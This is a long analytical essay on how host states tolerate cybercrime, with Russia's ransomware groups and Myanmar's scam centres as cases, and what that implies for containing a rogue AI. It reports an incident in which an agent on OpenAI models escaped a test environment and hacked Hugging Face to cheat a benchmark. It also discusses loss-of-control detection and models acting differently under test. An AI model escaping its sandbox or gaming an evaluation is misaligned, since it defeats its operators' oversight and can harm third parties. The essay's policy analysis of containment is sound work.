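# State tolerance of AI-driven cybercrime and the containment of rogue AI

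## State tolerance of cybercrime and what it takes to stop a rogue AI

Police have powers only inside their own country, but hackers can attack from anywhere with a network connection. When a gang in one country breaks into a hospital's computers in another, the hospital's government cannot lawfully arrest the gang or seize its servers. It has to ask the host state, meaning the state whose territory or infrastructure the gang uses. Some host states refuse. They know about the hacking and could act against it, but leave it alone because it brings in money or intelligence, or hurts a rival. The best-known example of this state tolerance is Russia's handling of ransomware groups.

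AI systems can now do much of the work of hacking. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human input. It runs on chips that are located in some country. If that country gains from a harmful AI, stopping the AI raises the same problem as stopping criminals whose government benefits from their crimes. The owner of the machines can switch the AI off, and so can the government with authority over the owner. If neither wants to, everyone else has to persuade, pay or threaten them, or break into the machines.

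There is no public case of a state knowingly sheltering an AI that no human controls. The evidence consists of the long record of how states have treated human criminals, a few AI-run intrusions in 2025 and 2026, and forecasts. The analogy with human criminals may not hold where an AI differs from a gang.

### How far a host state is to blame

The most useful vocabulary for discussing state tolerance of cybercrime predates modern AI. In *Beyond Attribution*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Jason Healey (2012) complained of analysts' "attribution fixation", the belief that they could not say which nation was behind an attack until forensics had identified the attacking machines. This bottom-up search rarely succeeds because the internet protects anonymity better than security. Healey argued that "who is to blame?" can matter more to a policymaker than "who did it?"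 He proposed working from the top down, by holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or citizens.

To make blame a matter of degree, he drew up a spectrum of state responsibility with ten levels.

| Healey's level | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates, but lacks the means to stop the attack |
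| State-ignored | Knows of the attack and takes no official action |
| State-encouraged | Leaves control to the attackers, but encourages them as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Leaves control to the attackers, but gives them some support |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates the attackers, for instance by suggesting operational details |
| State-ordered | Directs outside attackers to act on its behalf |
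| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of part of its own cyber forces, which carry out the attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own cyber forces |
| State-integrated | Combines its own forces and outside attackers in one operation |

Tolerance in the plain sense is the "state-ignored" level. A government that encourages attackers does more than tolerate them, and at the "state-ordered" level it is directing them. It is harder to tell from abroad whether a government can't stop an attack or won't. The servers used in the attack keep running in both cases, and a government that prefers to do nothing has good reason to claim that it can't act.

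Real relationships between states and hackers don't fit neatly on one level either. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, mapped the hackers who have served Russia's war on Ukraine. It found groups that the intelligence services commission, criminal gangs that the state tolerates, and private companies that knowingly supply the infrastructure. Some of the hackers acted entirely on their own, out of greed or political sympathy. The companies include "bulletproof" hosting firms, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. A harmful AI would need to get its servers from a firm of this kind.

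Healey wrote about human attackers, but his levels describe the government's conduct, so they apply to AI with little difficulty. If a government knows that an uncontrolled AI is running in a domestic data centre and does nothing, that is "state-ignored". If a military hacking system escapes its operators' control, the nearest level is "state-rogue-conducted". These levels don't settle legal liability. States dispute whether they are bound in cyberspace by due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm to others from their territory.

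### Three things the press calls "rogue AI"

In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared* is typical of the coverage, and The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) asked in its headline whether we had lost control. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It's not gone rogue," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. The agent's task was to complete a cybersecurity benchmark, and it cheated to do so.

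Both sides have a point, because the word "rogue" covers different situations. The Hugging Face incident was serious, and OpenAI itself called it unprecedented. But OpenAI operated the models, so it could turn them off. An agent that breaks its operator's limits while still running on systems the operator can turn off is an out-of-bounds agent.

People also use "rogue" for AI whose human owners are the ones breaking the rules. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) recalls an opinion piece in *Time* that suggested it might be necessary to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country defied a moratorium on AI development. The machines in such a data centre might do exactly what their owners want. Likewise, a spy agency or gang that sends an AI agent after a target is misusing a tool.

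A rogue AI in the strict sense acts against its operator's intent, and the operator can no longer stop it. One candidate is the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, an AI that could run long hacking campaigns against well-defended networks unaided. Researchers more often use the term "loss of control". The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition is somewhat wider than the strict sense of a rogue AI, because oversight can fail in this way while someone can still shut the AI down.

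A host state's useful options depend on whether it is dealing with people misusing a tool, an out-of-bounds agent, or a rogue AI. The police can arrest people who misuse a tool, and a phone call to the operator may be enough to stop an out-of-bounds agent. Neither works on a rogue AI, so the remaining option is to act on the hardware it runs on. The host state has more power over hardware on its soil than anyone abroad.

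### What containment requires

Containing a harmful AI takes five steps: detecting its activity, attributing that activity, locating the compute (the chips and data centres) that every running copy uses, cutting off that compute, and preventing a restart. The host state's help matters little at first but becomes very important by the last steps.

Detection can often begin without the host state's help, because victims notice intrusions and developers monitor their own models. But Somani and colleagues found detection weak. Governments and companies have no common framework for deciding which capabilities or warning signs indicate a loss of control, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Current methods rely on pre-release tests and the developer's own monitoring, but a model may behave differently when tested. Detection is even harder with open models,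 which anyone can run and modify with little oversight. Once an AI runs from copied files on rented servers, its developer can't monitor it. The hosting company and local network operators hold the useful records, and a foreign investigator needs the host state's help to get them.

Attribution has a technical part, which identifies the machines and people involved, and a legal part, which makes a state answerable. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis exercises at RAND that showed how much depends on attribution. Over four sessions, groups that included current and former US officials played the president's senior security advisers. In the fictional crisis, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled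 AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through systems worldwide.

Before that news arrived, the players could not settle on a response because the best options were incompatible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for a show of force around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the spread. They did find a few measures worth taking in either case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An exercise can show how officials reason but not how a real crisis would go. Still, it seems that a wrong attribution can make an enemy of the host state whose help everyone needs.

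The next step is to find the machines, which involves tracing network traffic and untangling company records. Nussbaum describes how an AI business might avoid regulation. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. If an AI rented its servers through such a chain, investigators would have to file requests in several countries. But the host state can demand the lease and inspect the building. RAND's players thought that even the US government would depend on what the owners and operators of affected networks chose to tell it.

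The host state matters most in cutting off a rogue AI's compute. It can order the data centre to shut the machines down and, if the company refuses, send someone to disconnect them. Outsiders have cruder options, which include blocking traffic at their own end, sanctioning the hosting company, hacking into the servers or, at the extreme, bombing the building. Even a willing host may fail. The players in the exercises doubted that the United States could carry out a targeted shutdown of compromised systems at home, and they noted that many of the robots involved might be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate too.

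Experience with human cybercrime suggests that the last step is the one that will go wrong. Chatham House says recent police operations, including the takedown of the ransomware group LockBit, have had real tactical results and have possibly reduced ransomware activity significantly. But members of broken-up groups have often joined successor groups or changed their methods, and most of the hosting firms, cryptocurrency exchanges and suppliers behind them have survived. To resume after a takedown, an AI needs a stored copy of its files and enough suitable chips, whereas a gang needs time to regroup.

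That makes containment a weakest-link problem, because one country that tolerates the AI can undo the work of the others. As a made-up example, if copies were running in ten countries and each government independently had a 95 per cent chance of cooperating fully, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 60 per cent (0.95^10).

### The host state's calculation

Why would a government be the tolerant one? Suppose it knows of a harmful operation on its territory and has the means to stop it. If it lets the operation run, it keeps the gain that the operation brings, B, and saves the cost of enforcement, C. On the other side, it risks a penalty S from other states, which arrives with probability p. It also suffers a share s of the total damage D. It tolerates the operation if

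B + C > pS + sD

The gain can be money, intelligence or a rival's trouble, and even a gain that is small by world standards can matter to a small country. Nussbaum points to flags of convenience. Shipowners register a large part of the world's ocean-going fleet in a few small countries, such as Panama and Liberia, to escape costly safety, tax and labour rules, and those countries benefit extensively from their looser rules. He expected AI businesses to seek out lax jurisdictions in the same way, and more easily, since AI is harder to track than a ship. His forecast concerned firms avoiding regulation rather than AI beyond anyone's control.

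As an illustration with invented numbers, let B be 40, C 10, p 0.1, S 200, s 0.01 and D 1,000. The left side is 40 + 10 = 50. The right side is 30, made up of an expected penalty of 0.1 × 200 = 20 and the host's own share of the damage, 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The host is 20 better off doing nothing. It therefore tolerates damage of 1,000, of which 990 falls on other people, for a gain and a saving that total 50.

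With everything else fixed, the host would break even between tolerance and enforcement if the chance of a penalty doubled to 0.2 or the penalty doubled to 400. Total damage would have to triple to 3,000 to have the same effect, because the host counts only a hundredth of it. Help with enforcement would not be enough, because even if other states paid the whole of C, the host would still have 40 in favor of tolerance and 30 against. This host doesn't want to act, and technical assistance suits governments that want to act but can't.

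The probability p depends partly on attribution. Before other states penalise a host, they have to establish that the operation ran from its territory with its knowledge, and then decide to act. If the chance of establishing this is 0.2 and the chance of acting on it is 0.5, p is 0.1, as in the example. If the attackers hide their tracks well enough to halve the chance of establishing the facts to 0.1, p falls to 0.05 and the expected penalty drops from 20 to 10. Total damage would then have to reach 4,000 before the host broke even.

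Chatham House describes this effect in Russia, where the use of proxies makes attribution difficult and helps insulate both the state and the hackers from sanctions. AI could push p lower still. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists the end of confident attribution among four ways deterrence could fail. It also warns that it might be impossible to deter or threaten a rogue AI itself. If that is right, any deterrence has to work on the humans around the AI, and the host government is the obvious candidate.

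Healey's approach is one way to raise p, since it holds a state responsible for what comes from its territory without waiting for forensic investigators to identify the machines. But it also leads to more mistakes. A host that did not know about the AI, or could not stop it, might face penalties just when others most need its cooperation. RAND's players faced this problem with China.

Whether a state that shelters gangs would also shelter a rogue AI depends heavily on s, the host's share of the damage. Criminals can keep s small by sparing victims at home. A rogue AI has made no such bargain, or may not keep one. If s rises from 0.01 to 0.05 in the example, the host's own damage rises from 10 to 50 and the right side becomes 70, so the host shuts the AI down out of self-interest. This is probably the best reason to expect states to tolerate rogue AI less than ransomware.

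It assumes that the host knows s in advance. A government that mistakes the AI for an ordinary gang, or believes it has the system under control, will keep using the old figure and let the AI operate. By the time the government discovers its error, the AI may have had months to gather resources. Somani and colleagues warn that containment measures may be ineffective if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

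## Russia and the ransomware groups it leaves alone

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the larger groups, a core team writes the software, and outside hackers, known as affiliates, use it to break into networks and share the ransom with the core team. Many of the core teams live in Russia and attack foreigners, and the Russian police have mostly left them alone.

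The most detailed studies of this arrangement come from Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence on hackers. Its 2021 report, *Dark Covenant*, described a loose web of spoken and unspoken agreements between criminals and officials. Two years later the company found that the invasion of Ukraine had deepened some of these ties. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) argues that Russia has moved from passively tolerating the criminals to actively managing them, shielding those who are useful to it and arresting some of those who aren't.

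### The terms of protection

The firmest condition is not to attack Russia or countries friendly to it. Ransomware operators forbid their affiliates to attack the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Since May 2024, according to Recorded Future, they have also blocked attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. This wider ban doesn't seem to stop every attack. Extortion websites listed 100 Indian victims in 2024, more than any other Asian country, though some of those attacks may predate the ban or come from groups with no tie to Russia.

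The rule against attacking Russian victims holds because the people who run the groups live within reach of the Russian police and can expel an affiliate who hits a Russian company.

Recorded Future thinks it most likely that the criminals pay security officers for protection and that the officers also call on them for stolen data or attacks. Criminals describe a similar arrangement. In a forum thread about Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data, one user thought its developers were safe in Russia, even if they had to give a cut to the "structures". Another warned that the money would eventually run out and their own side would turn on them.

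In April 2025 Russian police arrested the chief executive and a co-founder of Aeza, a hosting firm popular with criminals. Aeza had links to a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign and was based in a former centre of the Wagner mercenary group. But it allegedly also hosted BlackSprut, an online drug market that had advertised on billboards in Moscow. Recorded Future suspects that the authorities stopped tolerating Aeza because of its link to drug sales inside Russia.

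The cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex lost its protection in Russia because of foreign pressure. American and European authorities seized its infrastructure in September 2024, alleging that it laundered money for ransomware groups and other criminals. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced that it had arrested nearly 100 people and seized $16 million in rubles. Raids on that scale, in several regions, would be hard to prepare in a week. Recorded Future infers that investigators had been watching Cryptex for some time and acted when leaving it alone became more damaging internationally.

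Russia has treated the leaders of Conti and Trickbot, two closely linked gangs, more leniently. German police say that Vitalii Kovalev led both, and in 2025 they announced that he had been added to the European Union's most-wanted list. As of September 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him.

### What the evidence can prove

Some of the most detailed official claims that the Russian state directs cybercriminals concern Evil Corp, a Moscow gang that extorted at least $300 million. The United States indicted and sanctioned its leader, Maksim Yakubets, in December 2019. According to RFE/RL, American officials alleged at the time that he worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and that his projects for the state included acquiring confidential documents.

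Britain's National Crime Agency, in *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), added that Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp before 2019 with attacks and espionage against NATO allies. Yakubets's father-in-law, the former senior FSB official Eduard Benderskiy, was key to this relationship. After the 2019 sanctions, he used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing the gang. On Healey's spectrum of state responsibility, attacking on instructions is "state-ordered", while shielding a gang from the police is closer to "state-encouraged", so Evil Corp seems to have moved from the first category to the second within a few years.

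No court has tested these claims, because the people indicted stay in Russia and are not tried. The charges may not mention the state. According to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Unseals Indictment of Evil Corp Member*, the 2024 case against Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, covers computer fraud and a money-laundering conspiracy. The claims about tasking come from sanctions notices and agency statements, and governments rarely publish the intelligence behind them. Governments also make mistakes. Kharon's *Mistaken identity leads US to delist Evil Corp companies, reports say* recounts that the Treasury reportedly removed companies from its Evil Corp list because it had confused two men named Denis Gusev.

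Conti's leaked chats are useful evidence because its members weren't writing for the public. In the messages, a senior member called "Professor" gave the GRU, Russian military intelligence, a list to review. He also knew that his contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information about COVID-19. Conti broke into the American security contractor Academi in July 2020, and the Russian government apparently received some of the files. Recorded Future can't tell whether anyone ordered the break-in or Conti's members volunteered out of patriotism, and it calls the evidence that the state gave Conti tasks anecdotal.

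Criminals also have reason to exaggerate their connections, since powerful friends reassure colleagues and frighten rivals. Some of the claims are hearsay. For example, in leaked messages from Black Basta, a later ransomware group, a malware developer called "Chuck" claimed that Trickbot's leader was linked to the FSB.

Black Basta's members evidently thought that Russian police posed a real risk. After the arrest of a REvil-linked hacker in November 2023, they wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and other data they had shared with him. The Black Basta messages also mention detentions neither the Russian nor the English-language press had reported, so outsiders probably undercount how often Russia detains hackers. Some of these detentions were short, and Recorded Future interprets them as harassment that keeps the hackers dependent.

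On 13 July 2026, the British government said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that Russian intelligence agencies had tasked criminals with collecting intelligence to support Russia's military and foreign policy. It also said Russia had used logins stolen with Lumma for espionage around the world. If this is right, even a gang that only wants money produces something useful to the state. As with Evil Corp, the public cannot check the intelligence behind these claims. Legal responsibility is even harder to establish because, as Chatham House explains, the thresholds for attributing a proxy's conduct to a state are high.

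### REvil, from the 2021 attacks to the courtroom

The REvil case is the best test of whether Moscow can act against ransomware when it wants to. In spring 2021, one attack shut down Colonial Pipeline and caused fuel shortages on the American east coast. Another hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor. Before the two presidents met, the White House press secretary said Joe Biden would tell Vladimir Putin that "responsible states do not harbor ransomware criminals" (Fortune, *Biden will ask Putin to take action against Russia's ransomware criminals*, 2021).

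They met in Geneva on 16 June. Biden gave Putin a list of 16 entities that he wanted off limits to attack, according to Computing's *Biden to Putin*, and said he expected Russia to act against the groups on its territory. S&P Global (2021) reported that he also asked Putin to imagine American criminals attacking the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and reminded him that the United States had significant cyber capabilities. Putin denied any government involvement in the Colonial attack.

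Less than three weeks later, over the Fourth of July weekend, REvil attacked Kaseya, a software company in Florida, and used its servers to spread ransomware to more than 1,000 businesses, including a Swedish supermarket chain. Biden pressed Putin again by phone. REvil shut down later that year, before Russia made any arrests.

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses and arrested 14 members of REvil. It said it had acted on an appeal from the American authorities, who had told it about the group's leader. The FSB seized 426 million rubles, more than $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 "premium cars", according to Krebs on Security (2022). An American official said one of the arrested men was responsible for the Colonial attack, according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang*. Russia had 100,000 troops on the Ukrainian border at the time,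 and many experts thought the raids were meant to ease the tension.

Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later. By May a defence lawyer was telling the Russian press that the case had stalled for lack of American help, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports* (2022). The charges over attacks on foreign companies went no further. Prosecutors concentrated on bank-card fraud, and only eight of the 14 men came to court.

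A military court in St Petersburg convicted four REvil members in October 2024 (Dissent, 2024, *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court*). All four were convicted of illegal dealing in means of payment, and two also of using and distributing malicious programs. The shortest sentence was four and a half years. In June 2025 the other four defendants were sentenced to five years each but released, because the court decided that they had already served enough time in detention. The court confiscated two BMWs, a Mercedes and more than $1 million in cash from two of them (The Record, 2025, *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud*).

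More than three years in detention is a real punishment, so the case was not entirely a sham. But the punishment was light by American standards. A US court sentenced the REvil affiliate Yaroslav Vasinsky to 13 years, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

The January raids show that the FSB could find these people and arrest them all at once. They don't quite show that it could have done so alone, since it had American information. REvil had already closed, so Moscow gave up little by acting. Russian officials have a fair argument about what came next, because much of the evidence of the attack on Kaseya is on American machines and a Russian prosecutor would need American help to get it.

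Russian courts still convicted the men of card fraud, and most of its victims were also American. Russia made the Cryptex arrests in October 2024, more than two years after its cooperation with Washington broke down. The loss of American cooperation might explain why a particular charge failed, but it doesn't explain why Russia has left Kovalev alone.

Moscow's incentives had changed more than its abilities. In January 2022 it could hope to benefit from American goodwill. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments were imposing heavy sanctions anyway, so sheltering a few hackers added little to the penalties Russia faced.

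### Servers that stay online

Ransomware groups need servers for their extortion sites, their control software and the data they steal. They rent many of these servers from bulletproof hosts, which can ignore complaints as long as their own government doesn't force them to act on them.

One such firm is Media Land, which Western governments accuse of renting servers to ransomware and phishing gangs. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it in November 2025. The sanctions freeze any assets it has in the three countries and bar people there from doing business with it. The European Union followed in July 2026, as Koroleva (2026) reported in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*.

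Hosts can get around sanctions by moving their infrastructure. After the United States sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, the company moved part of its infrastructure to a Serbian provider and to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, but kept taking payments through Russian systems such as Mir. Recorded Future calls it typical for a firm to adapt by spreading its machines across borders while keeping its income at home. The November sanctions also targeted Hypercore, according to ITPro's *The US, UK and Australia just imposed sanctions*. Another host, Stark Industries, moved some of its infrastructure to a Moscow company before sanctions arrived.

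Russian arrests did more to hurt Aeza's standing with criminals. Customers complained of downtime and frozen payments, and one forum banned the company for scamming. But customers could move to rival Russian hosts, which were soon advertising special offers to Aeza's "refugees".

A rogue AI that turned to such hosts would be harder to restore than an extortion site. Extortion sites run on ordinary servers, but a large AI model needs specialised chips, which fewer hosts can replace at short notice. This would matter less for an AI agent that kept only its tools on the rented server and reached its model over the internet.

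### What the takedowns achieved

Operation Endgame is the largest recent attempt to damage this economy from outside. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced it in May 2024, and the partners staged a second big round in May 2025. They first targeted loaders, which criminals use to install ransomware on machines they have already infected, and later targeted botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and money launderers, including Cryptex. They also released videos about named suspects, partly to frighten others into informing on them.

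The operation did create distrust. Ransomware operators advertised less openly, vetted affiliates more strictly and sometimes demanded deposits of $5,000 from newcomers. Forum users urged each other to leave Telegram for decentralised messaging services. Some questioned whether cybercrime was still worth the risk of decades in prison.

Even so, criminal services recovered quickly. The takedown of Lumma's infrastructure in May 2025 pushed its sellers into private channels, but about three months later, on 29 August, they were again advertising updates on a public forum. Britain said in its July 2026 statement, more than a year after the takedown, that Lumma had claimed at least 2,100 victims in the country within six months.

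Ransomware in general shows the same resilience. Recorded Future counted 192 new variants in the last eight months of 2024 (24 a month) and 236 in the first nine months of 2025 (26 a month). New extortion sites rose from about four a month to nearly seven. Many of the newcomers were amateurs who used leaked code or reposted other gangs' victims, so these counts overstate the growth in serious crime.

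Income is probably a better measure, and it fell by 35 per cent. Victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, according to figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, cited by Recorded Future. Endgame can't explain most of that drop, because two of the biggest groups collapsed before it began. LockBit collapsed after a police operation in February 2024, and ALPHV collapsed when its operators ran off with their affiliates' money.

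Figures on ransom payments in 2025 are mixed. The security company Sophos put the median payment at $1 million, half the 2024 figure. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, found that its median payment rose by 80 per cent in the first quarter to $200,000, while the average barely changed from about $553,000. The two firms draw on different sets of victims, and a few large ransoms can shift the figures for a single quarter. Recorded Future concluded that gangs were still receiving fewer payments in the first half of 2025.

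Sanctions on named people can also reduce a gang's income, even when nobody can arrest them. The National Crime Agency says the 2019 sanctions made it harder for Evil Corp to collect ransoms and forced it to rebuild. Its members adapted by writing new ransomware under other names or using LockBit's. The agency judges that the harm they caused fell significantly, but it took part in the campaign it is assessing.

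### Corruption, weakness or policy

Corruption explains part of Russia's record of arresting some hackers and protecting others. In 2022 Russian police arrested six hackers in Perm who ran large online shops for stolen card data. Russia usually arrests hackers who target Russians, but this data came from Americans. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) describes how a Russian court later imprisoned an FSB officer, Tsaregorodtsev, for taking bribes from cybercriminals. In January 2025 the state seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former member of the Investigative Committee, in a bribery case tied to leaders of a criminal forum. Officials who can earn such sums have a strong reason to sell protection, whatever the Kremlin wants. Evil Corp's protection after 2019 may have depended as much on its leader's well-placed father-in-law as on any state decision.

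Weak police capacity explains much less of why Russia leaves these groups alone. Russian police had helped American investigators long before REvil. Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals* recounts a case in which they seized computers and let the Americans copy one, which turned out to hold the key evidence. The REvil and Cryptex raids suggest that Russian police still have the skills.

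Prisoner exchanges are evidence that Russia's tolerance of hackers is deliberate policy. In August 2024 a multinational swap returned the hackers Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin to Russia, and in February 2025 another exchange returned Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering money. A government that bargains for convicted criminals presumably values them. But Seleznev is the son of a member of parliament, and Klyushin's company had Kremlin contracts, so the swaps are better evidence of how Russia treats well-connected hackers than of how it treats the average ransomware affiliate.

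Recorded Future's phrase "managed market" may suggest more coordination than the evidence supports. The company itself acknowledges bribery and rivalry between agencies. Some Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic to them, but that the police sided with the Americans. Most plausibly, Moscow tolerates the criminals by default and lets its agencies use, tax or punish them as they see fit. This is still a policy, because Moscow could change the default and doesn't. It intervenes when a case becomes embarrassing or a concession looks useful.

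Better hacking tools would not give Russia a reason to stop tolerating ransomware groups. In a 2026 commentary for the think tank CEPA, a writer argues that criminals in sanctuaries such as Russia can use AI to strengthen their attacks, while the penalties for hacking have been negligible for decades. The writer sees this as a foreign policy failure that AI guardrails can do little to fix.

Putin denied at Geneva that his government protected ransomware operators, and Russian officials have since said that American accusations come without evidence. The Record reported that a Russian deputy minister claimed US intelligence agencies and their allies often back the fraud gangs that target Russians.

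Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said the White House unilaterally left a joint working group on cybercrime in March 2022, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. In December 2025 he said work could resume under a 1999 treaty on mutual legal assistance if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). Russia could show that the offer is serious by prosecuting Kovalev or shutting down Media Land, neither of which requires a working group. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union adopted their first joint package of cyber sanctions, whose targets included developers of Trickbot, Conti and Lumma.

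## Myanmar's scam centres and North Korea's thefts

Russia's government could arrest most of the ransomware operators it leaves alone. Myanmar's military junta has a harder choice about the scam centres on its borders, because the militias that protect them also fight on its side in a civil war. In North Korea, the state's own hackers commit the thefts. In both Myanmar and North Korea, the crime helps pay for armed force.

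### What the scam gangs buy

A scam centre is an office where people trick strangers online into handing over their savings. The biggest ones in Myanmar are walled compounds run mostly by Chinese crime syndicates, and many of the workers are captives. Recruiters lure them with fake offers of jobs in Thailand and smuggle them across the border, where bosses use violence and invented debts to keep them working. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people worked in Myanmar's compounds, most of them trafficked.

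*Scamland Myanmar*, a study by Ruser (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives the fullest account of who protects the compounds. Ruser used satellite images to map 27 compounds in Myawaddy, a township on the Thai border. The built-up area inside the border compounds has grown by an average of 13.5 acres a month since the army seized power in 2021. He cites an estimate that such scams cost victims about $64 billion worldwide in 2023, and a UN estimate of nearly $40 billion for East and Southeast Asia. Neither estimate gives a separate figure for Myanmar.

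The syndicates depend on local armed groups for land. Before the pandemic, they ran casinos on the border, and militias charged them high prices for the land. When travel stopped and the casinos emptied, the syndicates turned to fraud. The most important landlord is now the Karen Border Guard Force (BGF), a militia allied with the junta that also calls itself the Karen National Army. The BGF guards KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and another militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), guards a compound five minutes away.

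Guards protect the scam centres' gates, and utility companies on both sides of the border supply electricity and generator fuel. Phone towers and Starlink satellite terminals provide internet access. Private ferries bring people over the river from Thailand without passing a border post. The fences, cameras and watchtowers keep workers in as well as intruders out. Airstrikes have hit a town three kilometres from KK Park, but the fighting has barely affected the compound.

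The militias take the rent and give the junta their loyalty. OCCRP's *Myanmar Militia Group at Center of Cyber-scam Network, Activists Say* (2024) reports an allegation by the activist group Justice For Myanmar that the junta also protects and profits from the BGF's crimes. Both militias deny protecting scammers.

### Why the junta leaves them alone

Myanmar's army has rewarded its allies with ways to make money since the 1960s, when it let friendly militias traffic opium. From the late 1980s it offered rebel groups timber, gems and other concessions in return for ceasefires. After the 2021 coup, resistance forces captured much of the countryside where those resources are, so the junta had less to offer. A scam compound needs only buildings and a power supply, and it makes far more money per acre than logging.

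The junta has good reason to fear losing its militias. When one of them changed sides in 2023, the army lost most of Karenni State. When resistance forces took the city of Myawaddy in 2024, the BGF took it back. If the junta seriously raided the BGF's compounds, it could lose a border city. Ruser concludes that while the junta is fighting for survival, it will be unwilling and unable to dismantle the industry.

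Ruser's argument is persuasive for the border but explains less about the rest of the country, where he found scam centres spreading through territory under direct army control in early 2025. Greed may explain some of those. MoeMaKa's *The fight against scam compounds* (2025) describes armed groups so short of cash that they came to depend on protecting scammers. Some of the junta's opponents have also been involved in the business. Firms close to leaders of the Karen National Union, which is fighting the army, leased the land for KK Park. The union has since removed the officials responsible and taken a harder line.

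### Closed in one town, open in the next

China has closed more of Myanmar's scam industry than anyone else. For years it pressed the junta to act in Laukkai, a city on the Chinese border, but the junta kept protecting the militia that ran scam centres there. In October 2023 the militia reportedly shot more than 60 Chinese citizens who were trying to escape. The junta then arrested some of the militia's leaders and sent them to China, but a week after the shooting three rebel groups launched an offensive. They had won China's backing by making the removal of scam centres one of their aims. Within weeks of the rebels capturing Laukkai, more than 40,000 Chinese citizens had gone home, including nearly 3,000 wanted by the police.

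China also persuaded the United Wa State Army, its closest ally in Myanmar, to clear scammers out of the large area the army controls. Many of the gangs moved to the Thai border.

In February 2025 Thailand tried to shut down Myanmar's scam centres by cutting off electricity, internet and fuel to five border areas. More than 7,000 workers left the compounds in that year's crackdown, according to UN drugs office figures reported by the American broadcaster PBS. But the gangs soon got their supplies from Hpa-An, a city under the junta's control, and some installed solar panels. C4ADS, a research group, examined satellite images of 21 compounds in Myawaddy and found that 14 had expanded or started new construction during the year.

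In late 2025 the junta itself raided KK Park. OpIndia's *Myanmar military blows up online scam centres in Myawaddy* (2025) reports the junta's claim that it had demolished 217 of the park's 635 buildings by 23 November. The junta also said it had detained 12,586 foreigners since the end of January and deported 9,978 of them through Thailand. Analysts told PBS that some of the people leading the raid had profited from scams over the years.

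In 2026 the junta then demolished buildings in Shwe Kokko, the BGF's headquarters and another big scam town. The BGF agreed to the demolition, according to a local source in Karen News' *Junta demolishes more telecom scam buildings in Shwe Kokko* (2026). The junta did not publish the names of the people who ran the businesses. Residents quoted in Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* called the campaign political theatre.

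After the junta told the DKBA's leaders in July to cut their ties with scammers, gangs began moving from DKBA territory near Myawaddy to Payathonzu, a border town well to the south that the DKBA also controls. According to Karen News' *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026), hundreds of labourers were working around the clock there to build new compounds.

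By November, gangs from Shwe Kokko were taking the same road south. Soldiers and militiamen at three checkpoints, whose forces were supposed to be shutting the industry down, collected at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) for each Chinese national they let through, according to DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026).

Other gangs have moved to the cities. Police arrested more than 220 people in three raids in Yangon, the commercial capital, between 12 and 22 November 2026, according to DVB's *Myanmar authorities scrutinize foreigners in Yangon as scam syndicates shift* (2026). One gang of 105 had worked from a house since May. On 27 November, soldiers in Tachileik, on another stretch of the Thai border, found 11 computers and nine people who had started scamming a week earlier, according to The Thaiger's *Myanmar arrests 26 Thais over alleged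 illegal gambling work*.

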